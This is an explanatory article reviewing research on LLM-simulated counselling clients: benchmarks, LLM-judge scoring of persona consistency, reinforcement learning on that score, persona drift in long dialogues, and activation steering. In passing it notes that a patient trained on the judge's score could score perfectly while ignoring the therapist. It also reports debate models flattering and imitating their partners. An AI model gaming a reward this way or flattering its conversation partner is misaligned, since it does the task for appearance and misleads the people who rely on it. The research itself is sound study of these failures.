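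Three of Eeyore's four data sources also supplied the crowd-sourced and acted conversations that Hoang and colleagues used as their human reference, so Eeyore may have learned some of its depressive manner from people who were acting.

### What human raters noticed

PatientAct has the most detailed ratings of these systems. Sabour and colleagues wrote 40 clinical situations, half about depression and half about anxiety. Four simulators, all using GPT-4o, played a client in each situation for 15 turns. The simulators were PatientAct, PATIENT-Ψ, AnnaAgent and ConsistentMI, which tracks a client's readiness to change. People with a background in psychology rated 80 of the 160 conversations without knowing which simulator had produced them, and GPT-5.4 rated all 160.

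| Score out of 5 | PatientAct, human raters | Best rival, human raters | PatientAct, LLM judge | Best rival, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent character | 4.37 | 3.98 | 4.35 | 4.40 |
| Pace of disclosure | 4.15 | 3.65 | 4.42 | 4.60 |
| Quality of resistance | 3.82 | 3.15 | 3.25 | 3.83 |
| Emotional authenticity | 4.15 | 3.83 | 4.17 | 4.12 |
| Behavioural realism | 4.15 | 3.52 | 3.85 | 3.60 |

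The human raters put PatientAct first on every measure, with its biggest leads in resistance (0.67) and realism (0.63). The LLM judge, GPT-5.4, rated PATIENT-Ψ above PatientAct for consistency and pace of disclosure, and ConsistentMI above it for resistance. Sabour and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.4 favours text close to its own model family's usual style, and that ConsistentMI's more structured resistance is easier for a model to recognise.

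The LLM judge and people disagreed even more about a simplified PatientAct that skipped the steps for choosing a reaction, a behaviour and a form of resistance. The judge scored it above the full system on all five questions, while people scored it below on all five. A designer who relied on the judge would have removed steps that made the clients more believable to people.

Another simplified version put the whole profile in the prompt. Its realism score from human raters fell to 3.27, below PATIENT-Ψ's 3.52, even though PatientAct's profiles are richer. This result casts doubt on Sabour and colleagues' conclusion that a deeper profile improves realism more than software that changes the client's behaviour during the session. The deeper profile seems to have helped only when the software controlled how much of it the model could see, perhaps because a model given the whole profile reveals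 more of it.

The Adaptive Virtual Patient also did better than a static version with everything in the prompt. Thirteen licensed practitioners and seven clinical students each talked to adaptive and static versions of two patients, Sam and Alex. Alex is a bank employee whose brother has died. GPT-4o-mini wrote the patients' replies and also labelled how much they disclosed, from 1 (guarded) to 3 (highly sensitive). Average disclosure by the adaptive patients rose from 1.0 in the first tenth of a session to 1.8 in the last tenth, while the static patients averaged 1.7 in both.

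The static version was a weak comparison, because its prompt contained the most sensitive topics from the start and no instruction to hold them back. The researchers therefore replayed the trainees' messages to a version told to begin guarded and open up as trust grew. It still disclosed sensitive material in 42 per cent of its turns, compared with 15 per cent for the adaptive patient. This suggests that withholding information from a model works better than telling it to be discreet, although a replay can't show how trainees would have responded to the new answers.

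The trainees' behaviour affected the patient's disclosure less than the design intended. Disclosure tended to rise after exploratory messages, but empathy had no measurable effect from one turn to the next. Exploration and empathy together explained only 4 per cent of the variation in how disclosure changed. A trainee could reasonably conclude from such a patient that asking questions encourages disclosure but showing sympathy does not.

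The participants' own ratings were mixed. They found the adaptive Alex somewhat more realistic than the static one (4.55 against 4.20 out of 5) and slightly more responsive to their empathy (4.00 against 3.75). But they rated the adaptive Sam less responsive than the static Sam (2.70 against 3.20), although this difference could be due to chance. In a conversation of about 14 turns, a client who opens up slowly can look like one who isn't reacting. One therapist thought the static Sam would suit "a VERY new trainee" and the adaptive Sam would suit someone more advanced.

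### A believable person or another script

These repairs replace one set of habits with another that somebody has written down. According to PatientAct's instructions, for example, a client naturally pulls back after two or more turns of therapeutic work in a row. That is a sensible observation about people in therapy, but the instruction applies to every client. Dennis and the other forty-nine widowers in his training course would all tend to retreat after two good turns, and a trainee who practised every week might learn to expect it.

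Raters who see a few conversations may not notice this. PatientAct's raters gave its written profiles 4.2 out of 5 for diversity, but nobody compared the variety of the resulting conversations with that of real sessions. Sabour and colleagues also made the profiles unrepresentative by leaving out the secure attachment style, partly because a model's ordinary cooperative behaviour already resembles it. People with this style find it fairly easy to trust others, and they made up 21 per cent of those in a large review of clinical samples.

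A script based on a theory of counselling also tends to confirm the theory. An Evoke-Sim client opens up to a counsellor who follows motivational interviewing and refuses one who doesn't. This helps check whether a counsellor follows the method, but it can't show whether the method would have helped that smoker. One of the three AI counsellors in the Evoke-Sim experiment also received the simulator's information about the client's state, which no counsellor has about a real client.

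Still, an actor could play Dennis convincingly while following instructions such as "don't mention the car park unless she's patient with you". The rules need to fit the particular person, depend on what the counsellor does and leave room for surprise. PatientAct meets the first two requirements better than a fixed instruction to be resistant, since its clients have different memories, habits and ways of losing trust. The human ratings suggest that this makes a noticeable difference within a single session.

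PatientAct's response to bad counselling is less certain. Every PatientAct conversation in the study used the same AI therapist, which Sabour and colleagues had told to respect changes of subject and never push for insight. In their system, both behaviours preserve or build trust. The ratings therefore don't show whether the simulated client would believably lose trust in a clumsy trainee, which is one of the main things a practice client should do.

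The larger gap is the lack of real clients in the comparisons.

| System | What came from real people | What the researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| PatientAct | Trust levels from 212 counselling sessions | Three other simulators |
| ResistClient | Counselling conversations, with artificial resistance added | Three other simulators and six general models |
| Adaptive Virtual Patient | The balance of skills, from nearly 2,000 hours of therapy | Versions with different prompts or rules |
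| Eeyore | 3,042 conversations, some of them acted or crowd-sourced | Two other simulators |
| Evoke-Sim | 83 profiles of smokers | A client with the full profile in its prompt |

These comparisons show that designers can make simulated clients less forthcoming and more believable than earlier simulations, but raters never used the same form to judge a real client, or even an actor.

*Know You Before You Speak* (2026) presents a simulator called DynPatient. The researchers compared how often simulated and real clients took each kind of action, and found a closer match than with an earlier simulator. They still call DynPatient an approximation, and use it only to compare AI counsellors with one another. A similar mix of actions also doesn't show that simulated clients take them at realistic points in a conversation.

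## How persona consistency is measured

Counsellors can't read every conversation a simulator produces, so researchers usually score consistency automatically, most often with an LLM judge. Developers can then train a model to raise the score, which makes a poor measure more harmful because the model learns whatever the measure wrongly rewards.

In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) proposed three scores for persona consistency. One of their worries was that simulated patients with depression tended to be "cured" after a few turns.

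### Three scores for one dialogue

All three scores use Llama 3.1 70B as a judge, $J$, which compares two texts and returns 1 if they are consistent and 0 if they aren't.

Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of the client's lines that fit the profile. If $P$ is the profile and $r_1$ to $r_T$ are the client's lines, then

$$C_{\text{profile}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

The judge sees the profile and a single line, without the rest of the conversation.

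Line-to-line consistency is the share of lines, after the opening one, that don't conflict with anything the client said earlier:

$$C_{\text{lines}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\,\min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)$$

Because of the minimum, one conflict is enough to fail a line. Here the judge reads the conversation so far but not the profile.

Q&A consistency works like a quiz. The judge writes $K=5$ multiple-choice questions about the profile, with correct answers $a_1$ to $a_K$. The model playing the client answers them in character during the dialogue. If $\hat{a}_{t,k}$ is its answer to question $k$ at line $t$, the score is the share of correct answers:

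$$C_{\text{Q\&A}} = \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(a_k, \hat{a}_{t,k})$$

Suppose that, according to his profile, Dennis, the invented widower, takes no pleasure in anything, has told nobody about the car park and isn't speaking to his daughter. Halfway through a conversation, he becomes cheerful for no reason.

| Dennis's line | Fits the profile | Fits his earlier lines |
|---|---|---|
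| "I'm awake at four most mornings." | 1 | – |
| "I'm not ringing my daughter. She knows where I am." | 1 | 1 |
| "Maureen's coat's still on the hook. I walk round it." | 1 | 1 |
| "Lovely bright day, though. I feel on top of the world." | 0 | 1 |
| "The lads from the depot are off to the coast on Saturday. I can't wait." | 0 | 1 |
| "I'm a lucky man, when you think about it." | 0 | 1 |

The profile score is 3/6, or 0.5, but the line-to-line score is 5/5, or 1.0, because none of Dennis's statements contradicts another. A man can wake at four, refuse to ring his daughter and still look forward to a day at the coast. The Q&A score could also be perfect, because the model still has the profile in its input when it answers the questions. It can correctly answer that Dennis is grieving and then go back to chatting about the seaside.

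Now suppose that after the third line the counsellor leaves the coat alone for a while, then gently asks what that day was like. "I was parking the car," says Dennis. "She went while I was parking the car." He says it's a relief to have told someone, then adds that he might ring his daughter tonight. A judge given these lines one at a time could fail all three, because the profile describes a man who tells nobody, enjoys nothing and isn't speaking to his daughter. The profile score is again 0.5. The line-to-line score drops to 0.8, because he had said he wouldn't ring her. The Dennis who responds to good counselling therefore gets the same profile score as the one who cheers up for no reason, and a lower line-to-line score.

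Something similar happened in a dialogue that Abdulhai and colleagues published. Henry, a construction manager, hides his frustration behind jokes and thinks talking about feelings is a waste of time. He deflects the therapist's first few questions. When the therapist asks what he is afraid of finding, he admits he fears people will discover he isn't as put together as he pretends. The judge failed this line because it showed vulnerability. Henry may have opened up too soon, but nobody could decide that from the profile and the line alone. The researchers acknowledge that their approach may penalise justified changes in tone or perspective.

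### Five models playing patients

Abdulhai and colleagues tested three small open models in dialogues of 10, 20, 40 and 60 turns. The models played patients, students and casual chat partners. GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 patient profiles, covering problems such as depression, anxiety and grief. The researchers also tried two larger models on a sample of 30 conversations. The table gives the scores for the patient role.

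| Model playing the patient | Fits the profile | Fits earlier lines | Q&A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.665 | 0.984 | 0.854 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.863 | 0.964 | 0.810 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.657 | 0.681 | 0.779 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.459 | 0.892 | 0.767 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.639 | 0.891 | 0.771 |

Most of these patients rarely contradicted themselves but often departed from their profiles, as the cheerful Dennis does. The two larger models could follow a profile when playing students and chat partners, scoring at least 0.94, but they scored below all three small models when playing patients.

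The set-up may partly explain the result. The researchers told the simulated therapist to push gently past surface-level answers, and some of the profiles described guarded or avoidant people. A patient who opened up in response would lose points even if the change was natural.

In longer dialogues, comparing a character's lines only with one another can miss its drift from the assigned profile. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama played a patient, its score for consistency with the profile fell from 0.738 at 10 turns to 0.571 at 60. Yet line-to-line consistency tended to rise with length for both Llama and Mistral. The researchers suggest that after a character departs from its profile, its inconsistent lines agree with each other. In one casual chat, a simulated woman from West Virginia copied her partner's sentence about the parks around Duluth and repeated it twice, so her last three lines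 were consistent with one another but described someone else's home.

To check the judge, 30 people rated sample lines on a six-point scale, which the researchers reduced to "consistent" or "inconsistent". On whether patients' lines fitted their profiles, the judge agreed with people 88 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.453. People agreed with one another about patients' lines 75 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.259. Across all roles, the average kappa was 0.552 between the judge and people and 0.303 among people. (These averages come from the paper's tables. Its text gives lower ones.)

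The researchers compared the judge with the human consensus, in which individual mistakes partly cancel out, so its higher agreement doesn't mean it is better than a person. The low agreement among people suggests that they lack a shared idea of what counts as out of character for someone in distress. Some of the low agreement also arises because kappa tends to be low when most lines get the same label. If two raters each call 90 per cent of lines consistent, they will agree on 82 per cent by chance, and actual agreement of 90 per cent gives a kappa of only 0.44.

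Some of the judge's published verdicts are wrong. One simulated student, whose profile called for connecting different subjects, kept linking Homer to tragedy and philosophy. The judge explained that all five of the student's lines fitted the profile, but then gave the answer that meant "contradicts" for three of them, so the student scored 0.4.

### Training a model on the score

Abdulhai and colleagues next used the profile score as a reward in reinforcement learning. The 8-billion-parameter Llama wrote a patient's line, the judge scored it, and the PPO algorithm made highly scored lines more likely. In the patient role, the average score rose from 0.657 to 0.904, and the share of lines the judge marked as out of character fell from about a third to about a tenth.

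Two other training methods made the patient less consistent. Imitating the collected dialogues lowered its score to 0.561, perhaps because the models that produced them often strayed from their profiles. Learning from a fixed set of lines labelled good or bad lowered it to 0.339. The PPO-trained patient also stayed closer to its profile in long conversations, although its score fell from 0.953 at 10 turns to 0.877 at 60.

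The gain is large, but the researchers measured it with the same score and the same judge that they used for the training reward. They report that human ratings of ten dialogues from the trained models supported it. However, the reward does not depend on whether the patient responds to the therapist, so a patient who mentioned a symptom in every line and ignored every question could score 1.0.

GPT-4o-mini graded ten conversations by the trained model in each role. As a patient, the model scored 40 per cent for adaptivity and 50 per cent for coherence, compared with 72 and 96 per cent as a chat partner. A simulated patient can therefore score 0.9 for consistency and still adapt poorly to what the therapist says. The grades cover only trained models, so we can't tell from them whether training made the patients less adaptive.

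### Asking the same questions before and during the dialogue

Drift can also be measured without a judge, as Luo and Laban (2026) do in *SPASM*. Before the dialogue, they ask the model three questions in character: which values guide its decisions, how it usually copes with stress or uncertainty, and what motivates it. They ask again at set points during the dialogue, in a separate copy so that the answers don't affect the conversation. An embedding model then turns each answer into a list of numbers, $E(A)$, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. If $A^{(0)}$ is the answer before the dialogue and $A^{(t)}$ the answer at turn $t$,

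$$\text{Drift}^{(t)} = 1 - \cos\big(E(A^{(0)}),\, E(A^{(t)})\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, so an unchanged answer gives a drift of 0. If Dennis first says he copes by keeping busy, his drift should be small if he later says he finds jobs to do, and larger if he later says he talks things over with friends.

This measure avoids a judge's mistaken verdicts and can pick up gradual change. But the separate copy still contains the profile, so the answers may stay the same even if the lines the counsellor reads change. The question about emotion covers how the persona usually copes, not how he feels now, so Dennis could turn cheerful without changing his answer. The measure compares each answer with the model's own earlier answer, which may have been wrong from the start. And if Dennis learned during the session that talking helps, the measure would count that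 as drift.

Luo and Laban used the measure to test a change in how each model receives the transcript. Their software labels every message as the receiving model's own or its partner's. In conversations of up to 20 turns with GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus, the labels reduced drift in the coping answers by 0.03 to 0.04. The reduction is hard to interpret without knowing how large a difference a counsellor would notice.

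Relabelling had a much clearer effect on echoing, in which one speaker takes on the other's role or manner, as when a client starts giving the counsellor advice. Human annotators found echoing in 9 to 82 per cent of ordinary dialogues, depending on the pair of models, and in none of the relabelled ones. When GPT-4o-mini played both speakers, relabelling reduced the rate from 82 per cent to zero but changed drift in the coping answers by only 0.04. A model can evidently lose its role in conversation and still describe its character in much the same way.

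### Self-reports and outside observers

Clinical psychologists often compare what patients report about themselves with what other people observe. Gonnermann-Müller et al. and Haase et al. used this method with LLM judges as the observers. In *Stable Personas*, the self-reports remained stable while the observed ADHD traits weakened.

A later experiment helps explain the gap. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, play students in conversations of nine exchanges. After every third exchange, the model filled in an ADHD questionnaire in a separate branch of the conversation, and the observers rated the previous three exchanges. In free conversation, the observers' scores for students with strong ADHD traits fell by 4.0 points out of 36, while the self-reports changed by 0.1.

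The researchers then replaced the free conversation with fixed questions about lectures, group work and homework, and the observers' scores fell by only 0.1 points. Fixed questions gave the students regular chances to describe being distracted or restless, while a free conversation could move on to other things. The traits may therefore have shown less in free conversation without the character having changed. Similarly, Dennis can avoid the subject of Maureen once the counsellor stops mentioning her. However, repeated questions can force a trait back into the conversation, so a steady score under questioning doesn't guarantee steady behaviour in ordinary talk.

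A different weakness of self-reports is that they may not show whether a model is using its profile at all. Models told only "You are a student" gave themselves an average of 18.2, almost the same as the 18.0 average for models told to show moderate ADHD traits. The observers easily told these groups apart, scoring them 4.4 and 16.6.

*PICon* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) makes questions harder to answer from the profile by building each one on earlier answers, as an interrogator would. It checks whether the persona contradicts itself, gets facts about the world wrong, or changes its answer when asked again. The study also questioned 63 real people, and even persona systems that earlier studies had found highly consistent did worse than these people. The human comparison is valuable because real people misremember things and contradict themselves. Without one, we can't say whether a real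 widower would score 1.0 or 0.8 on the measures that Abdulhai and colleagues proposed.

### When LLM judges and experts disagree

LLM judges do best when the answer is stated plainly in the text. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026), a judge matched human annotators on whether medical facts agreed with the patient's profile, with an F1 score of 0.93. The score was 0.77 for facts the researchers had deliberately altered, and the annotators also disagreed more with each other about those facts.

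Judging a client's manner is harder, especially when the counsellor behaves badly. Rudolph, Engert and Albrecht (2026), in *Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training*, tested a German practice client played by Vicuna 13B, an old open model. In each of 164 test cases, the model was given a conversation so far and a new message from the counsellor, and wrote one reply. In 54 cases the message was unusual. The counsellor might ask for the longest river in the world, recommend locking a teenage son in his room, or tell the client not to waste their time.

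| Is the reply true to the persona? | GPT-4 | Three human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 66% | 80–90% |
| Partly | 10% | 7–11% |
| No | 24% | 1–9% |

More than 65 per cent of the replies that GPT-4 rejected came after the unusual messages. GPT-4 mostly penalised the client for the counsellor's mistakes, such as asking the same question twice or giving unethical advice. In an earlier evaluation of the same client, without these messages, GPT-4 and the human raters had largely agreed.

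This is a serious fault in a judge of practice clients, who have to cope with clumsy trainees, and it makes the profile score harder to fix. The judge in Abdulhai and colleagues' study couldn't recognise justified change because its input left out the other speaker's words. GPT-4's input included them, but it blamed the client for them. Judges can also have trouble telling characters apart. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could identify who was speaking in dialogue from novels, scripts and videos. People were right 90.8 per cent of the time, and the models did worse.

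The human ratings in Rudolph and colleagues' study weren't a reliable standard either, since Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was only 0.28 for persona consistency. The raters mostly agreed on which replies were good but disagreed about the doubtful ones. In a separate test, they sorted and ranked replies from eight versions of different models side by side, and alpha rose to 0.60. People seem to find it easier to rank several clients than to score one.

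LLM judges can also miss evasion. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), three LLM judges and two clinicians labelled 95 simulated emergency-care conversations to see whether AI doctors gave in to their patients. The LLM panel and the clinicians agreed almost perfectly on whether the doctor gave in, with kappas of 0.94 and 0.96. But the panel never labelled a conversation as avoidance, which one clinician found in 5 per cent of cases and the other in 11 per cent. These labels were for doctors, but a judge that misses avoidance would also be a poor judge of Dennis, whose main habit is changing the subject.

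A designer can't correct for these disagreements by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, because judges err in both directions. GPT-4 was much stricter than the people who rated the German client. The judge in Luo and Laban's study reported echoing in 3 to 24 per cent of relabelled dialogues where people found none, but in the ordinary dialogues it usually reported less than people did. Judges may also rank simulators wrongly, as the LLM judge of PatientAct did on several measures. *DischargeBench* (2026) tests AI systems that explain hospital discharge instructions. A judge and physicians agreed about the general quality of the conversations but not about which were better, with rank correlations of only 0.21 between physicians and 0.28 between physicians and the judge.

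### Separating justified change from drift

Even a perfect measure of consistency wouldn't measure realism. In one of the German test cases, the counsellor told the client to leave the chat if it wasn't helping, and the client replied, "Okay, thanks for the help." The reply contradicts nothing, but GPT-4 and the human raters all judged that it lacked emotion. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues also point out that moderate ADHD varies with the situation in real people, so a perfectly stable portrayal of it may be unrealistic.

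Realism and consistency with the profile need separate scores. For example, counsellors rated ResistClient above its closest rival for realism but slightly below it for consistency. The form in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* scores the two separately and also has yes-or-no flags for errors such as disclosing too much.

Telling justified change from drift also requires a standard that can change during the dialogue. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) describes a persona as a set of slots, each with a correct value at every turn. If $z$ is the correct value of slot $k$ at turn $t$ of dialogue $j$, and $b(z)$ is the probability that the model gives it, then

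$$\text{Drift} = \frac{100}{|S|}\sum_{(j,t,k)\in S}\Big(1 - b_{j,t}^{k}\big(z_{j,t}^{k}\big)\Big)$$

where $S$ is the set of all labelled slots and turns. A separate score, belief update accuracy, covers only the turns where reliable evidence should change or confirm a value. It is the percentage of these for which the model's most probable value is correct. A model that never changes its mind can't do well on this score just by being stable.

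Dennis could have a slot for whether he is willing to discuss the day Maureen died. The correct value would be "no" for his first three lines and would change to "yes" once the counsellor had been patient enough. Describing that day at the start would count as drift, and still refusing to discuss it after an hour of excellent counselling would count as a failed update.

The correct values are easy to decide when someone mentions that they have moved house, but harder to decide with grief. Two experienced counsellors might expect Dennis to open up at different points, or not at all, and both could be right. These scores also measure the state the model maintains, not its replies, so a client could have the right state and still say the wrong thing.

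*CPM-MultiAgent* (2026), which simulates patients' changing emotions, uses a more flexible approach that allows several reactions to count as believable. Raters score whether an emotional change is plausible after a particular event, and separately whether the patient's emotions are continuous over a whole dialogue. The cheerful Dennis would score badly on both, while the Dennis who opened up after being asked gently could score well.

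For counselling, this seems more practical than setting a single correct value for every turn, but human experts should probably do the scoring. When students talked to the simulated patients, four LLM judges gave average scores of 2.85 to 3.41 out of 5 for overall quality, while experts gave 4.22. Another option is to run the same client with a good counsellor and a bad one, as PatientHub did for resistance. If Dennis opens up equally to both, the counselling did not cause his change of heart, even if each transcript looks plausible.

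## Whether personas weaken over long dialogues, and why

Most tests of simulated clients stop well short of a full counselling session. In PatientHub, for example, Sabour and colleagues ran each session for 15 turns, with a prompt to wrap up at turn 13. A client that is still in character when the test ends could break character later if personas weaken simply because a conversation goes on.

Models lose their assigned characters in long conversations. It is harder to tell whether length itself is the cause, because a longer conversation also contains more of the other speaker's words, more changes of subject and more of the model's own earlier replies.

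### Eight exchanges in 2024

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other, each with its own instruction, such as to always answer in French or to sound joyful. They then went back to each exchange, replaced the partner's message with a test question and had the model answer again. A short program scored each answer, for example by how confidently a language detector identified it as French, so the test needed no LLM judge.

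In 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B followed its instruction less and less as each one went on, drifting significantly within eight exchanges. It also began to follow its partner's instruction, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages. Picking up that instruction doesn't fully explain the drift, because the researchers still found drift when the partner had no instruction. GPT-3.5 drifted too.

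Both models are long out of date, and replying in French is much simpler than portraying a widower. But later models given fuller characters also drift.

### A hundred exchanges in character

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, December 2025) tested seven models on dialogues of more than 100 exchanges, longer than 99.99 per cent of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot use. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron. They played eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the manager Michael Scott from *The Office*.

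The user's messages came from a fixed list, so they did not depend on the model's replies. In one kind of dialogue, the user asked the character interview questions, such as where it grew up. In the other, the user made requests that real people had sent to chatbots, such as for a shortbread recipe or a four-day itinerary for Lyon.

An LLM judge scored each of the model's lines for knowledge of the character's background, for style and for staying in character. The researchers also cut every dialogue at ten points, from start to end, and asked the same test questions after each cut, with more of the dialogue preceding them each time.

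All three scores fell as the dialogues went on, and fell further when the user made requests than when the user asked about the character. Answers to test questions about the character's life and expertise got worse in both kinds of dialogue. The models' personality scores moved away from the character's and towards those of the same model with no persona. For example, Gemma 3 27B, playing a witch from the television series *Salem*, at first gave advice on staging a massacre for a TV show. After 102 exchanges, it refused to give such advice, even for fiction.

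Even the longest dialogues fitted easily within each model's context window, so running out of room doesn't explain why the personas weakened. Larger models lost less of the character, but still lost some. The scores depend on a judge, which one of the researchers checked against 250 of their own ratings (kappa = 0.65).

A counselling session is more like the interviews than the requests, because the counsellor mostly asks about the client's life. A simulated client might therefore drift more slowly than a tutor or travel agent with a persona. But an unknown character like Dennis might drift faster than a famous one like HAL 9000, because models were trained on a lot of text about HAL and have only a few paragraphs of profile for Dennis. Nobody has tested this.

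### Newer models and an attentive friend

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) found a steep decline in much newer models. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 played students with moderate or strong ADHD who were telling a friend about their school day. The friend, also a model, listened with interest, asked open questions and told no stories of its own. Each conversation had 28 turns, 14 per speaker. After every four turns, the same four models rated the student's visible symptoms from 0 to 54.

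Without any help, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. The researchers then tried several ways of reminding the model who it was playing. Each reminder was visible to the model for only one reply.

| Help during the conversation | Score in first four turns | Score in last four turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 |
| Two-sentence reminder to follow the persona | 26.9 | 10.9 |
| The whole profile again | 26.3 | 13.2 |
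| Advice on which symptoms to show more or less | 26.6 | 18.9 |

For the results in the table, the researchers gave the general reminder and the repeated profile at fixed times. They also tried waiting until the score had changed noticeably, but this worked no better overall, perhaps because the character had already slipped by then. Another model wrote the specific advice after comparing the student's recent behaviour with the opening turns, and this advice slowed the later decline by 87 per cent. That result is partly circular, because the advice and the final score used the same 18 symptoms.

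The friend never pressed the student to improve, so a symptom can become less visible without that pressure. But, as in the earlier ADHD experiments, the symptoms may have shown less only because the conversation moved on. The judges were also language models. They agreed closely with one another, but nobody compared their ratings with a person's.

### A shrinking share of the context

The simplest explanation for drift is that the profile becomes a smaller and smaller part of what the model reads. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every earlier token a weight, called attention, that affects how much it contributes. The model has many attention heads that do this in parallel, and in each head the weights add up to 1. If the profile has $n$ tokens and $a_{t,i}$ is the weight on token $i$ when the text is $t$ tokens long, the profile's share is

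$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_{t,i}$$

If all tokens had equal weight, a profile of $n$ tokens would get $n/t$ of the attention after $t$ tokens. A 400-token profile would get 40 per cent after 1,000 tokens and 4 per cent after 10,000.

Li and colleagues measured this share in one attention head of a small Llama 2 model. It stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between replies. Equal weights would have produced a smooth decline. The researchers use a simplified mathematical model to explain the pattern: the language model's own words stay within a narrow range of its internal states, while the other speaker's words can widen that range.

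This shows that attention and obedience fell together, but doesn't prove that one caused the other. Leins and colleagues provide some support for a causal link, because bringing the profile back had an immediate effect. The model's symptom score rose by 0.8 points on average in stretches of conversation where it had just received the whole profile again. It fell by 5.2 in the other stretches, although these included the steep early decline.

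However, repeating the profile worked much less well than giving specific advice. A model may still have access to the description but fail to work out what it implies at that moment. Dennis's profile includes "You avoid talking about feelings" from the start, but the model playing him can more easily act on "She has just asked about the funeral, so talk about the car park charges."

Simulated public meetings give another reason to doubt that dilution explains everything. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) had models play real judges, councillors and school board members, but kept only the latest 1,024 tokens of the discussion, so the history stopped growing early on. When gpt-oss-120b had only a prompt, the share of its lines that a classifier matched to the right speaker still fell by 18 percentage points between the first and last tenth of a meeting. Versions trained on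 the speakers' own words changed little. The estimates are imprecise, but the profile's shrinking share of the context can't easily explain a decline after the history has reached its limit.

### Picking up the partner's manner

Another possible cause is that each speaker imitates the other's messages. To study this, Ko and Geiping (June 2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Each model first debated a copy of itself, and over the conversation it settled into its own style, whatever the topic. The researchers compare this style to an attractor, a state that a system tends to end up in. Models also settled into a style when they had no side to defend.

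The researchers then paired different models and measured how far each moved towards its partner's usual style. They represented each final message as a list of numbers. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are where models A and B end up when talking to themselves, and $m_A$ is where A ends up when talking to B, the pull on A is

$$p_A = \frac{(m_A - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A\rVert^2}$$

A value of 0 means A hasn't moved towards its partner, and 1 means it has moved the whole distance. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27. On average, the two speakers ended up 24 per cent closer together than they would have been after talking to themselves. They also moved in directions that the partner's usual style doesn't explain.

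The change showed in what the models wrote. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so too. Models that tended to flatter drew more flattery from others. Assigned opinions were less predictable. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to soften whichever side they were assigned, while Grok 4.1 held firmly to its position.

If debaters affect each other this much, a simulated client may sound different with each AI therapist for reasons unrelated to therapy. If the therapist flatters Dennis, for example, he may start praising her questions. But a debate is a poor substitute for counselling, and the debaters had a position to defend but no detailed character.

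### The assistant comes back

The third explanation is that the model returns to its trained default. This best fits the results of Luz de Araujo and colleagues on long dialogues. They collected words and phrases that distinguished the characters' answers from those of the same model without a persona, and found 41 per cent fewer of them after the full dialogue. The answers had moved closer to the model's default rather than becoming erratic.

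According to *Tracing the Persona Circuit*, persona drift often happens when the requested character is still present in the model but too weak to overcome its assistant-like habits. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) attributes a similar fading to models favouring recent text over distant instructions. The two explanations are compatible, because as the persona profile loses influence, the conversation partner's style and the model's own defaults shape the reply more.

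Researchers look for the assistant persona in a model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network calculates as it processes text. They average the activations in each of two situations and subtract one average from the other to get a direction. In an unrealistically small example, if the average activation is (3, 1) when a model speaks as a user and (1, 2) when it speaks as an assistant, the direction from assistant to user is (2, −1). Researchers can measure how far a new activation lies along that direction, or add some of the direction to the activations while the model writes, which they call steering.

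*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) applied this to Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions as 275 characters and as itself. The Assistant Axis is the average for the ordinary assistant minus the average for the characters. It closely matched the main way the characters differed from one another. Consultants and reviewers were near the assistant's end, and ghosts, hermits and bards were at the other.

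When researchers steered a model away from the assistant persona, it took on roles more fully. For example, when told to act as an economist, Qwen normally introduced itself as a language model, but after steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

### A direction for the user

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for the opposite character in September 2026. They took 720 real conversations between people and chatbots and had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on each one twice, once as the user and once as the assistant. If $h(d,\text{user})$ and $h(d,\text{asst})$ are the activations for conversation $d$, and $D$ is the set of conversations, the user role vector is

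$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\big(h(d,\text{user}) - h(d,\text{asst})\big)$$

Because both reflections cover the same conversation, differences in subject matter largely cancel out. To steer the model, the researchers changed each activation $h$ to

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Steering made the model's requests shorter and more casual. The vector also pointed mostly away from traits such as "cooperative" and "accommodating", though the opposition was modest.

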